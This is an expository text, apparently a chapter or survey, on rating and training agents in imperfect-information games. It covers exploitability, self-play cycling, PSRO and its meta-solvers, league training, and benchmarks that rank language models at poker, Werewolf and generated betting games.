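The formula gives zero for the three coin-tossers. It measures how close a whole line-up is to an equilibrium, but it doesn't bound any one agent's losses when the others change. It is therefore suitable for comparing algorithms that search for equilibria, as Li and colleagues do, but not for certifying a single agent as safe.

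Agents without a worst-case guarantee can still play well, but the evidence for this has to come from matches. Pluribus, for example, finished ahead of professionals at six-player tables after correction for luck.

### An opponent nobody may meet

The best response is computed with full knowledge of the policy's probabilities, which few real opponents have. Lisý and Bowling found Act1 the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested, but Slumbot beat it when the two programs played. All these programs lost heavily to an opponent with full access to their policies, far more than they lost to any rival. An evaluator who only needs to predict the next competition would learn more from the payoff table.

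Timbers and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary, and suggest that worst-case results matter less when adversaries have too little access to an agent to probe its behaviour. But access can be hard to limit. An opponent who plays enough hands can estimate a fixed policy from the agent's actions, and anyone who obtains a copy of the agent can train against it. Any opponent would notice within a few hands that an agent always folds, but it took researchers with access to Slumbot's policy to find its weaknesses.

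Rudolph and colleagues also give a practical argument for the measure, which is that agents with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably in complex games. Their matches support this when the differences in exploitability are large. When the differences are small, the less exploitable agent doesn't always win more. Bluffer, for example, is more exploitable than Caller but has higher average winnings.

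## Training new agents from the payoff table

The opponent that wins 1/24 of a chip per hand from the equilibrium mixture of Tight, Bluffer and Caller is not in the pool. A developer can add it, then train the next agent against the larger pool. The rating method then ranks finished agents and also determines which opponents each new agent learns to beat.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, a program trains against its latest version, and the improved version becomes the next opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* why this suits games that fit Elo's model. Self-play keeps the opponent close in strength, which matters because a learner that wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about which changes help. But the method assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats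 all the earlier ones.

Suppose a learner can choose only among the three Kuhn agents and starts as Tight. It switches to Bluffer, then to Caller, then back to Tight, each time choosing an agent that beats its current one. If the developer rates each version by 100-hand matches against the one before, the learner's Elo rating rises by about 780 points at the first switch, 160 at the second and 410 at the third. The total gain is about 1,350 points, even though the learner ends as the same agent it started as.

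### Policy-space response oracles

A remedy is to keep the old agents and train against a mixture of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. The method repeats four steps:

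1. Play the agents in the pool against one another and fill in the payoff table.
2. Solve the meta-game, which gives each agent a probability.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the pool and return to step 1.

Because the opponents do not change during step 3, we can use any reinforcement learning algorithm. In Kuhn poker, we can compute exact best responses instead. In the next table, we start from the three usual agents and use the Nash equilibrium in step 2. When two actions have the same expected payoff, the new agent checks or folds.

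| Turn | Equilibrium of the current pool | New agent | Chips per hand it wins from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tight 1/6, Bluffer 1/3, Caller 1/2 | Late Bluffer | 1/24 |
| 2 | Bluffer 1/3, Caller 1/3, Late Bluffer 1/3 | Trapper | 1/9 |
| 3 | Tight 1/4, Caller 1/4, Trapper 1/2 | Early Bluffer | 1/12 |

Late Bluffer plays like Tight, except that it bluffs with a J when it sits second. It beats Tight and Caller and loses narrowly to Bluffer. Tight drops out of the next equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the second player bluffs with a J two times in three, twice as often as in Kuhn's equilibrium policy. Trapper exploits this by checking a K in the first seat and calling the bluff.

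The mixture was easier to exploit after the second and third turns than after the first, so more training does not steadily reduce exploitability. The loop still reaches a true equilibrium eventually, because Kuhn poker has finitely many deterministic policies, and each turn either adds a new one or shows that nothing beats the current mixture. In the worst case, the loop has to add every policy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

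PSRO includes several older methods as special cases, which differ only in how they weight the agents in step 2. Iterated best response, a close relative of self-play, puts all the weight on the latest agent. Fictitious play weights all agents equally, and the double oracle algorithm uses the weights from a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO, and a parallel version that trains a fixed number of generations at once, in Leduc poker. Both lowered exploitability faster at first than the algorithm NFSP, but NFSP eventually reached a lower level. Lanctot and colleagues attributed this to NFSP's ability to mix its actions at every decision, whereas PSRO picks one whole policy before the hand begins. Against a set of fixed opponents, PSRO and its parallel version won more than NFSP. Rudolph and colleagues later tested PSRO in larger games and found it uncompetitive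 in most of them.

### What each solver trains against

The choice of solver in step 2 determines which opponents the new agent meets. For the first turn with the Kuhn agents, the options look like this:

| Solver | Tight | Bluffer | Caller | Most a response can win | Can an existing agent win that much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent only (Caller) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | Yes, Tight |
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | Yes, Bluffer |
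| α-Rank at infinite α | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | Yes, Bluffer |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/24 | No |

With a Nash solver, no pool member beats the mixture on average, so any response that does must be new. With equal weights, the oracle may return another copy of Bluffer. This is harmless in fictitious play, because the second copy increases Bluffer's share and so changes what the next agent trains against, but it slows progress. Equal weights also make each new agent train against the weakest early members of the pool, which a Nash solver would give no weight.

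Lanctot and colleagues warn that an agent trained to respond to a Nash equilibrium can overfit to it and fail to learn how to play in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. As a compromise, they make the solver give every agent some minimum probability, including agents the equilibrium would ignore. In Leduc poker, a high minimum worked best for lowering exploitability and a low one for beating weak players.

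Balduzzi and colleagues propose a different change, called rectified Nash. Each agent with weight in the equilibrium trains a successor against only the equilibrium members that it beats or ties. This is meant to make the pool more varied by amplifying each agent's strengths and ignoring its weaknesses. They argue that training on weaknesses makes the pool less varied in rock-paper-scissors, because practising rock against paper makes it more like scissors.

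The tests used Blotto, with ten coins and three battlefields, and a smoother variant called differentiable Lotto. With the same amount of training, the rectified pools beat those from equal weights, ordinary Nash and self-play in both games. Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted. Keeping all its past agents as a pool made it slightly better than equal weights and ordinary Nash in Blotto, so part of the advantage over self-play came from keeping old agents.

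Rectified Nash does badly in Kuhn poker. Among the three simple agents, Tight would train against Caller and itself, and the best response to that pair is Tight again. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) traces a similar failure step by step. Each seat had its own pool, which started with a policy that acts at random. The second seat's first trained policy beat everything in the first seat's pool. The first seat could then train only against the random policy, the one opponent it still beat, and it kept producing the same response. The second seat soon ran out of new opponents as well, and the loop stalled with five distinct policies. Muller and colleagues point out that rectified Nash was meant only for symmetric games, so treating the two seats as different players may have caused the failure.

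Correlated equilibria also change step 3. In games with more than two players, a correlated solution can put certain opponents together, such as two agents that coordinate. The trainer then has to draw whole line-ups, because drawing each opponent separately would produce combinations the solution never uses. The new agent looks for the largest gain from ignoring the mediator, the same quantity that deviation ratings minimise. Some of Lanctot and colleagues' solvers add up regrets and lead to an approximate correlated equilibrium, which is also an approximate Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

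### Using α-Rank inside the loop

Muller and colleagues wanted a solver for games with many players, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute. They chose α-Rank but found that it doesn't combine well with an ordinary best response. With the Kuhn agents, for example, the best response may be Bluffer, which is already in the pool, so the loop stops.

The paper's example is a game with five agents. X beats each of the others by a tiny margin, while A, B, C and D win and lose large amounts among themselves. Starting from C, the loop adds D, then A, then B. α-Rank then gives 1/3 each to A and B and 1/6 each to C and D. The best response to this mix is C again, because of its huge win over B, so the loop never finds X, the only agent α-Rank would rank first in the full game.

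They therefore replaced the objective. If $\pi_i$ is α-Rank's weight on agent $s_i$, the preference-based best response is the deterministic policy σ that maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbf{1}[\sigma \text{ beats } s_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a win of any size and 0 otherwise. X scores 1 and the next best, B, scores 1/2. In the Kuhn pool Late Bluffer scores 2/3, because it beats Tight and Caller, so the loop goes on.

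Counting wins but ignoring their size can lead to strange choices in poker. Suppose Late Bluffer called with a Q one time in three instead of always folding. It would then beat all three original agents, winning 1/9 of a chip per hand from Tight and 1/36 from each of the others. But its exploitability would be 7/36, higher than Caller's 1/6, because it would still always bluff with a J in the second seat.

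Muller and colleagues combine α-Rank with the new objective and call the result α-PSRO. They prove that in a symmetric two-player game it always finds at least part of the response graph's sink. When each player has a separate pool, it can get stuck unless the oracle must return a policy not yet in the pool. They tested it on a million random games of each size, with up to five players and 30 strategies per player. It recovered more of the sinks than ordinary best responses did, although in a given game each method usually found either nearly all of the sink or almost none of it.

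Their poker experiments used α-Rank with ordinary best responses, so they do not test the new objective. The researchers measured performance with NashConv. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank did about as well as an exact Nash solver, while equal weights were slower and rectified Nash stopped improving. α-Rank was also competitive in Kuhn poker with three to five players, and it was the fastest solver in three-player Leduc poker. This is encouraging for a solver that doesn't look for a Nash equilibrium, but the results average only two runs. The researchers also estimated each table entry from 100 simulated games, too few to detect an edge as small as Caller's over Bluffer.

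### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar replaced the solver with a simpler rule and ran many learners at once. The result was a league, a pool in which agents have different jobs. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) notes that self-play alone had not been enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes three types of agent:

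- **Main agents** train against the pool, which consists mostly of their own past versions, and are the ones that developers intend to use.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agent.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses in the whole league.

A main exploiter resembles the learned opponents that researchers use to estimate exploitability, except that the strategies it finds are added to the pool the main agent trains against. *Minimax Exploiter* describes main exploiters as training only against the latest main agent, while *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) includes earlier versions too.

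Main agents and league exploiters choose opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, which uses win rates instead of solving the payoff table. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which used a league to train football agents, explains that the rule favours opponents the learner cannot yet beat. The main agent therefore tries to beat everyone in the pool, whereas PSRO with a Nash solver would train it only against members of the equilibrium. This makes the league less sensitive to errors in the table, since one noisy result cannot remove an opponent from training. However, if the pool contains extra copies of an opponent the learner struggles against, the learner trains more against that opponent.

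In AlphaStar's league, exploiters join the pool when they win often enough or after a set number of steps. They then restart from a network trained on human games, so that each begins a new search. The main agents reached grandmaster level with this method, but the program also relied heavily on human data, so its success doesn't show how much the league contributed. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with less computing power, and a single exploiter period of the original length took more than ten days.

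### Comparing whole populations

A training run that keeps a pool produces many agents, so comparing two runs means comparing populations. Balduzzi and colleagues define the relative performance of a population *P* against a population *Q* as the value of a game in which one player picks from *P* and the other from *Q*:

$$v(P,Q)=\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q} p_i\,A_{ij}\,q_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the average result of agent *i* against agent *j*, and *p* and *q* are equilibrium mixtures. The value is the same whichever equilibrium the evaluator finds. If Elo's model fits the game, the formula simply compares the best agent of each run.

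Suppose one run produces Tight and Bluffer and another produces Tight and Caller. Bluffer leads the first run and Tight leads the second, but these rankings cannot be compared because they are based on different opponents. When the two populations play each other, the first plays Tight two-thirds of the time and Bluffer one-third, while the second plays Tight and Caller equally often. The first population wins 1/12 of a chip per hand. Comparing only the leaders would give 3/12, because it leaves out Caller, the second run's counter to Bluffer.

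A rating computed within one training run covers only that run's agents. Two runs' Elo curves can both rise by 1,000 points while one run cycles through strategies without improving and the other improves. Comparing the runs requires games between their agents, or games by both sets of agents against the same outside opponents.

Agents can also depend on the partners and rivals they trained with. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in a two-player laser tag game where each player sees only part of the map. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired players from separate runs. On three maps, these pairs earned 34%, 63% and 72% less reward than players who had trained together. With the parallel version of PSRO, the losses fell to 6%, 8% and 15%. In a game of collecting apples, where players hardly need to react to each other, the loss was almost zero even without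 PSRO.

Under relative performance, two populations draw if both can play an equilibrium mixture, even if one contains specialists that win far more against a weak opponent. If *Q* contained every possible policy, the measure would equal the negative of the lowest exploitability that any mixture of agents in *P* can reach.

### Solvers written by a language model

Researchers designed all the solvers above by hand. Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for better ones. In AlphaEvolve, a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeatedly edits a program, and the system keeps the versions that score well. Solvers scored better when PSRO reached lower exploitability after 100 turns in four small games. The model could write one solver to choose training opponents and another to choose the final mixture for evaluation.

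The search produced SHOR-PSRO. It combines regret matching, which gives more weight to agents that would have done better than the current mixture, with a pull towards the best agent, a bonus for variety and a schedule that changes all of these during training. The researchers removed its parts one by one. Results were much worse without regret matching. Removing the pull or the schedule slightly lowered exploitability in games outside the training set, which suggests that the model fitted those parts to the four training games.

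They kept the essentials in a simpler solver, PM-PSRO. For each player, let *u* list what every agent earns against the opponents' current mixtures, and let $\bar u$ be the plain average of that list. The solver repeats

$$R \leftarrow R + (u-\bar u), \qquad \sigma_j=\frac{\max(R_j,0)}{\sum_k \max(R_k,0)}$$

and returns the average of the mixtures σ. Ordinary regret matching subtracts what the current mixture earns, where PM-PSRO subtracts the average over all agents. It also runs for longer as the pool grows.

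The test covered 18 versions of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Blotto and Battleship, including 14 that the search had not used. Compared with five established solvers, including α-Rank and Nash, both new solvers ranked in the top three in every game and had the lowest exploitability in 12. In a typical unseen game, PM-PSRO's exploitability was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Both also beat the established solvers in thousands of random games with three to five players, unlike any of the training games.

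The same kind of search produced VAD-CFR, an improved version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which computes an equilibrium by adjusting play at every decision, without a pool of agents. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games. One of its most important changes was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average policy. A simplified version won 14 games and did about 24% better than VAD-CFR in a typical unseen game.

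The evidence for the solvers is strong in small games, but the experiments used exact payoffs and exact best responses. Real training has noisy payoffs and imperfect learners, which could cause more trouble for a solver that reacts sharply to small differences in the table. Li and colleagues also ran the search only once, so another run might find something different. They have no proof that the new solvers converge.

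### Keeping the hidden information in the meta-game

A payoff table treats each policy as a single choice, so PSRO can mix only whole policies. Tree-exploiting PSRO, a variant by Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, instead builds the empirical game as a tree with moves, chance events and hidden information. A player in this game can combine one agent's behaviour in one situation with another agent's behaviour elsewhere.

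In Kuhn poker the difference is large. Between them, Tight, Bluffer and Caller use both options with a J when nobody has bet (check or bet) and with a Q facing a bet (fold or call). A player mixing the three agents in the payoff table must bluff at the same rate in both seats, and must also call at the same rate in both. In a tree, the player can set each rate separately. Solving the tree gives Kuhn's equilibrium policy with γ = 1, which calls with a Q more often in the first seat than in the second. The three agents' actions are therefore enough for unexploitable play, and the loop has nothing left to add.

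Larger games need a coarser tree. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026), a branch can stand for a whole learned policy, and the tree can leave out some chance events. The method controls the tree's size by adding new behaviour in only a limited number of situations at each iteration, favouring those where the new response gains most.

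A tree also allows a stricter solution than a Nash equilibrium, which can include foolish plans for situations that equilibrium play never reaches. In a negotiation, for example, a player's threat to refuse a good offer might work only because nobody tests it. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such plans. It specifies what each player believes about the hidden facts in every situation, and each player's plan must be the best one given those beliefs. The beliefs must follow from the players' policies by Bayes' rule in situations that play can reach, and must satisfy a consistency condition elsewhere.

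Konicki and colleagues adapted CFR to compute such an equilibrium. Their algorithm updates both the beliefs and the policies after each round. In situations that play doesn't reach, it spreads belief evenly over the histories that contradict the policies least. They prove that it converges in two-player zero-sum games. They had no proof for general-sum games, so they tested it on about 2,000 trees from a card game related to Goofspiel. The most a player could gain by changing one action averaged about 0.01, in games with payoffs around 10. The algorithm took longer than ordinary CFR, but less than ten times as long.

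They then used the new equilibrium to choose training opponents, and compared it with a Nash equilibrium from ordinary CFR. They measured how much players could gain by deviating from each resulting solution in the full game. In the Goofspiel variant, the stricter equilibrium mostly led to better solutions, although each comparison covered only five trials. In a bargaining game with 25 trials, neither was clearly better. They suggest that the difference depends on how much hidden information remains in the tree. In the Goofspiel variant, the second player often has to act without seeing the first player's latest move, so beliefs matter throughout. In the bargaining game, players can reveal their hidden information early, which leaves them nothing to guess in much of the remaining tree.

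## Ranking language models that play hidden-information games

Many of the methods so far require the evaluator to train new agents or read a policy's action probabilities. Companies that sell access to language models usually offer neither option. The evaluator describes the position in words and gets back one action, so the ranking has to come from results, and every hand costs money. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, to play 5,000 hands of poker, or about 38 cents a hand.

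### Poker in Kaggle Game Arena

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, were adding poker and Werewolf to an arena that had started with chess. The poker game is heads-up no-limit hold'em, and both players start every hand with 100 big blinds. During a 100-hand session, models can read a record of earlier hands that includes both players' cards, even when somebody folded. This lets a model learn its opponent's habits much faster than in ordinary poker, where folded hands stay hidden. The prompt tells models to maximise their expected winnings, to play close to equilibrium by default, and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

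Ten models played 20,000 hands per pair in duplicate, 900,000 in all. *Game Arena* ranks them by average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. The latest published standings cover models available in February 2026:

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
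| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

This is the total bankroll rule of the old computer poker competitions, and it has the same weakness. The top nine models' winnings from one another cancel out, so their combined profit came entirely from GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and finished third overall, although it won a majority of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. The first two places are more secure. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, which makes it a Condorcet winner, and o3 lost only to GPT-5.2.

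The arena publishes these match percentages for every pair, so readers can look for cycles. The percentages are fairly noisy. If a match is one 100-hand session, each pair played 200 matches, and the standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's 55% against Gemini 3 Flash could be luck, but its 65% against Gemini 3 Pro probably isn't.

### Werewolf

Each game of Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six are four villagers, a seer who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who protects one player. By day the survivors debate and vote to exile someone. The villagers' side wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

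The two sides do not have equal chances. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under standard rules, the villagers' side won 73% of 500 games. The organisers changed the rules, for example by letting nobody leave the game after a tied vote, and that brought the figure down to 57%. A model's raw win rate still depends on which roles it happened to draw, so they rate models with a version of the three-player method that Liu and colleagues used for chatbots, with roles in place of prompts. Let $v(a,r)$ be the share of games that model *a* wins in role *r*. One player picks a role and the other two pick models *a* and *b*. The payoffs are

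$$u_A=v(a,r)-v(b,r),\qquad u_B=-u_A,\qquad u_{\text{role}}=|u_A|.$$

The role player therefore favours roles that separate the models. The organisers find the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and a model's rating is its average margin over models and roles drawn from that equilibrium. Before solving for it, they replace each gap in win rate with the probability that one model's true win rate is higher than the other's. This pulls uncertain comparisons towards 50%, so a noisy role gets less weight.

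Over 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of +0.10%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (−0.36%), GPT-5.2 (−1.12%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (−1.31%). GPT-5 mini was last of eight at −6.78%. Elo gives the same order but barely separates second from third, with ratings of 124 and 122. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in both Werewolf and chess but eighth of ten in poker, so a model's rank in one game does little to predict its rank in another.

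The equilibrium calculation adds less here than in a game between two agents. Each model has only one win rate in each role, so the payoffs cannot contain a cycle among models in that role. Those win rates are also averages over the other players in each game, so adding copies of a weak model would change the inputs to the equilibrium calculation. The organisers found no cycles in the full data using a separate count of how often one model won a game that another lost.

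They also tried to rank pairs of teammates, but the result was inconclusive because 48% of the comparisons between the 28 possible pairs had no data. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports a smaller Werewolf contest in which seven models have separate Elo ratings as wolf and as villager. Separate ratings are a simple way to handle the unequal roles, but each pair of models played only ten matches. A model with a true win rate of 60% would fail to win a majority of ten matches more than a third of the time.

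### A fixed opponent close to equilibrium

Provost and colleagues have every model play 5,000 hands against the same program, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. AIVAT removes much of the luck from the scores. Because the models never play each other, adding clones or weak rivals cannot change a model's score, and the results cannot form a cycle.

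All the models lost. GPT-5.3 did best, at −16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5.4 was at −17.8 ± 3.7, too close to tell apart (± one standard deviation). GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, lost 136. For comparison, a strong professional wins about 5 from ordinary opponents. Three models also appear in the Game Arena standings, and the order changes:

| Model | Average against nine other models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
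|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

Grok 4 did about as badly as always folding, which lost 64.6. In the arena it re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened the betting, and *Game Arena* attributes the success of this style mainly to weaker opponents. An opponent close to equilibrium makes few mistakes that this style can exploit. The comparison isn't exact, because the players here had twice as many chips and no memory of earlier hands. Grok 4 also trailed the other two by only about two standard deviations.

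As Provost and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed equilibrium opponent wins chips only from players who take actions that equilibrium play never takes, not from those who take the right actions at the wrong rates. Tight, Bluffer and Caller would all score zero on such a benchmark, even though they are exploitable. The models probably have such weaknesses too. GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best starting hands, so a re-raise revealed what it held. It also misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they had the same suit.

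Softmax's public poker ladder for AI policies computes each policy's exact exploitability in two small games, Kuhn and Leduc poker, and uses ordinary matches for hold'em.

*PokerSkill* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, against the same GTO Wizard program for at least 5,000 hands each. It puts the cost of evaluation at over $2,500 and estimates that scoring by chips won alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands. GTO Wizard says on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no model has beaten the program.

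### Newly generated betting games

Language models' training data includes a lot of text about poker, so a good result at the game may partly reflect memory. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of two-player betting games with hidden cards. It randomizes the deck, hand sizes, betting rounds, auctions and scoring, and rejects games that are badly unbalanced or too long. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

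Twelve models played 40,412 games, with each deal played twice in swapped seats and no memory between deals. The rating is like Elo but uses chips. If $y$ is how many chips more than model *j* model *i* gains in a game, the researchers fit

$$y=\alpha_i-\alpha_j+\text{noise}.$$

GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.94), followed by GPT-5.4 at +0.64 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at +0.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at +0.45. The intervals overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain, but Llama 3.3 70B was far behind at −2.56. A rating fitted to wins instead of chips ranked the models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two orders.

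Like Elo, this model assumes that advantages add up. The schedule was also uneven. The three newest models, which joined in September 2026, each met only three to five others, and 19 of the 66 possible pairs never met. Of the 47 pairs that did, 41 had results that agreed with the ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Any cycle must contain at least one result that contradicts the ranking, so there is no clear sign of a cycle in the overall margins.

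Averaging over 50 games also hides how much models' strengths vary from game to game. With Llama excluded, this variation was about 65% as large as the variation between models' overall strengths, though the estimate is imprecise. The gap between the best and worst model also grew from 3.3 chips over all games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Part of that increase comes from higher stakes, but after the researchers put the games on a common scale, the gap on the hardest games was still 1.35 times the overall gap.

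### Two rankings of the same Exploding Kittens agents

Ananda Kumar tested whether the scoring rule matters by ranking Exploding Kittens agents twice, once by Elo-style rating and once by match record, meaning the number of opponents beaten. The evaluation took 1,326,300 games.

The rankings by rating and by match record agreed only in part. In the last round robin, where twenty agents played 2,000 games per pair, the same agent topped both lists, winning all 19 of its matches but only 54.5% of its games. The agent rated second won eight matches, lost eleven and came ninth by match record. In the earlier round of fifty agents, the lists disagreed about first place, and 23 agents' positions differed by two or more places.

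Neither the agents' match record nor their rating predicted how they would do against two language models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The rank correlations were −0.12 and −0.28 respectively, and with twenty agents neither differs reliably from zero. The agents beat Qwen 8.5 games to one and Gemma 6.5 to one. Gemma named 21 illegal moves in 135,319 decisions and Qwen named none, so illegal moves don't explain the losses. Both models rarely used the game's strongest move, which passes an attack back to the opponent with extra turns, although the prompt spelled out the rule. The trained agents used it in 31.9% of their attacks, Qwen in 0.6% and Gemma in 3.7%.

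In other arenas, simpler failures such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves can decide games. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* models these failures separately from wins and losses, so that a model that plays well but often breaks the format doesn't look like a weak player. Its data cover 57 models and 30 games in about 38,000 matches, which is less than one match on average per pair of models in each game.

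### Who publishes results for each pair

Readers need the result of every pair to check a ranking for cycles. Game Arena publishes these results for poker and Werewolf, along with the full record of play. Ananda Kumar gives win–loss records and counts the cycles. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* reports one overall rating for each of 17 models, which played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. It ranks GPT-5.2 first, but a reader cannot tell from the rating alone whether GPT-5.2 won by beating the other strong models or by taking more chips from weak ones.

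Results for each pair of models are most needed in games known to produce cycles, such as Blotto. In one division of the Blotto contest in *MINDGAMES* (2026), a model that had won 126 of 162 games ranked above one that had won 30 of 31. The rating method, TrueSkill, accounts for opponents' strength, so this order may be right, but the gap between the ratings (46.0 and 44.5) is smaller than the uncertainty in the second one (2.2). The organisers released the games, so readers can work out the result for each pair.

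### Scoring every decision

A match result shows how much a model won but not which decisions were mistakes. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, score each decision against an equilibrium computed by a solver. They also ask the model, in a separate request that doesn't mention its chosen action, how likely it thinks each of the opponent's possible hidden cards is. They then measure how far the stated belief is from the correct one and check whether the action is a best response to the stated belief.

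Suppose a model sits second in Kuhn poker, holds a Q and faces a bet. An equilibrium opponent who bets at all in this situation bets a K three times as often as a J, so the correct belief is 75% K and 25% J. The distance between two beliefs *p* and *q* is

$$\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. A model that says "50% each" is 0.25 away. Under that belief, calling is worth 0 on average and folding costs a chip, so a model that states it and then folds contradicts itself.

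Kingston and colleagues tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and a tiny version of Dark Hex. The models' stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 from the correct ones. The models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. With the models' randomness switched off, they played the same action in every state in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium policy varies its action. A little randomness made such fixed play less common, but the results on beliefs still held.

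These scores depend on which equilibrium the solver finds. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks a K, and in another, never does. After a check, a second player holding a Q should believe that a K is as likely as a J in the first equilibrium and impossible in the second. The two correct probabilities of a K differ by 0.5, which is more than any model's average error. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures depend on the reference equilibrium. They claim only that the models' answers are inconsistent, since a model may act on a belief it doesn't state.

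Models this small don't represent the frontier. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from Shadarevian and colleagues, who computed exact equilibria for 27 of their generated games. Frontier models broke even against equilibrium play after adjusting for the value of the game, while weaker models lost to it. That rules out errors that lose many chips in those games, but a policy like Bluffer can break even this way and still be exploitable. When the researchers told models the opponent's strategy, the models won about 0.7 chips more per game, so they had not been able to work it out from a single deal.
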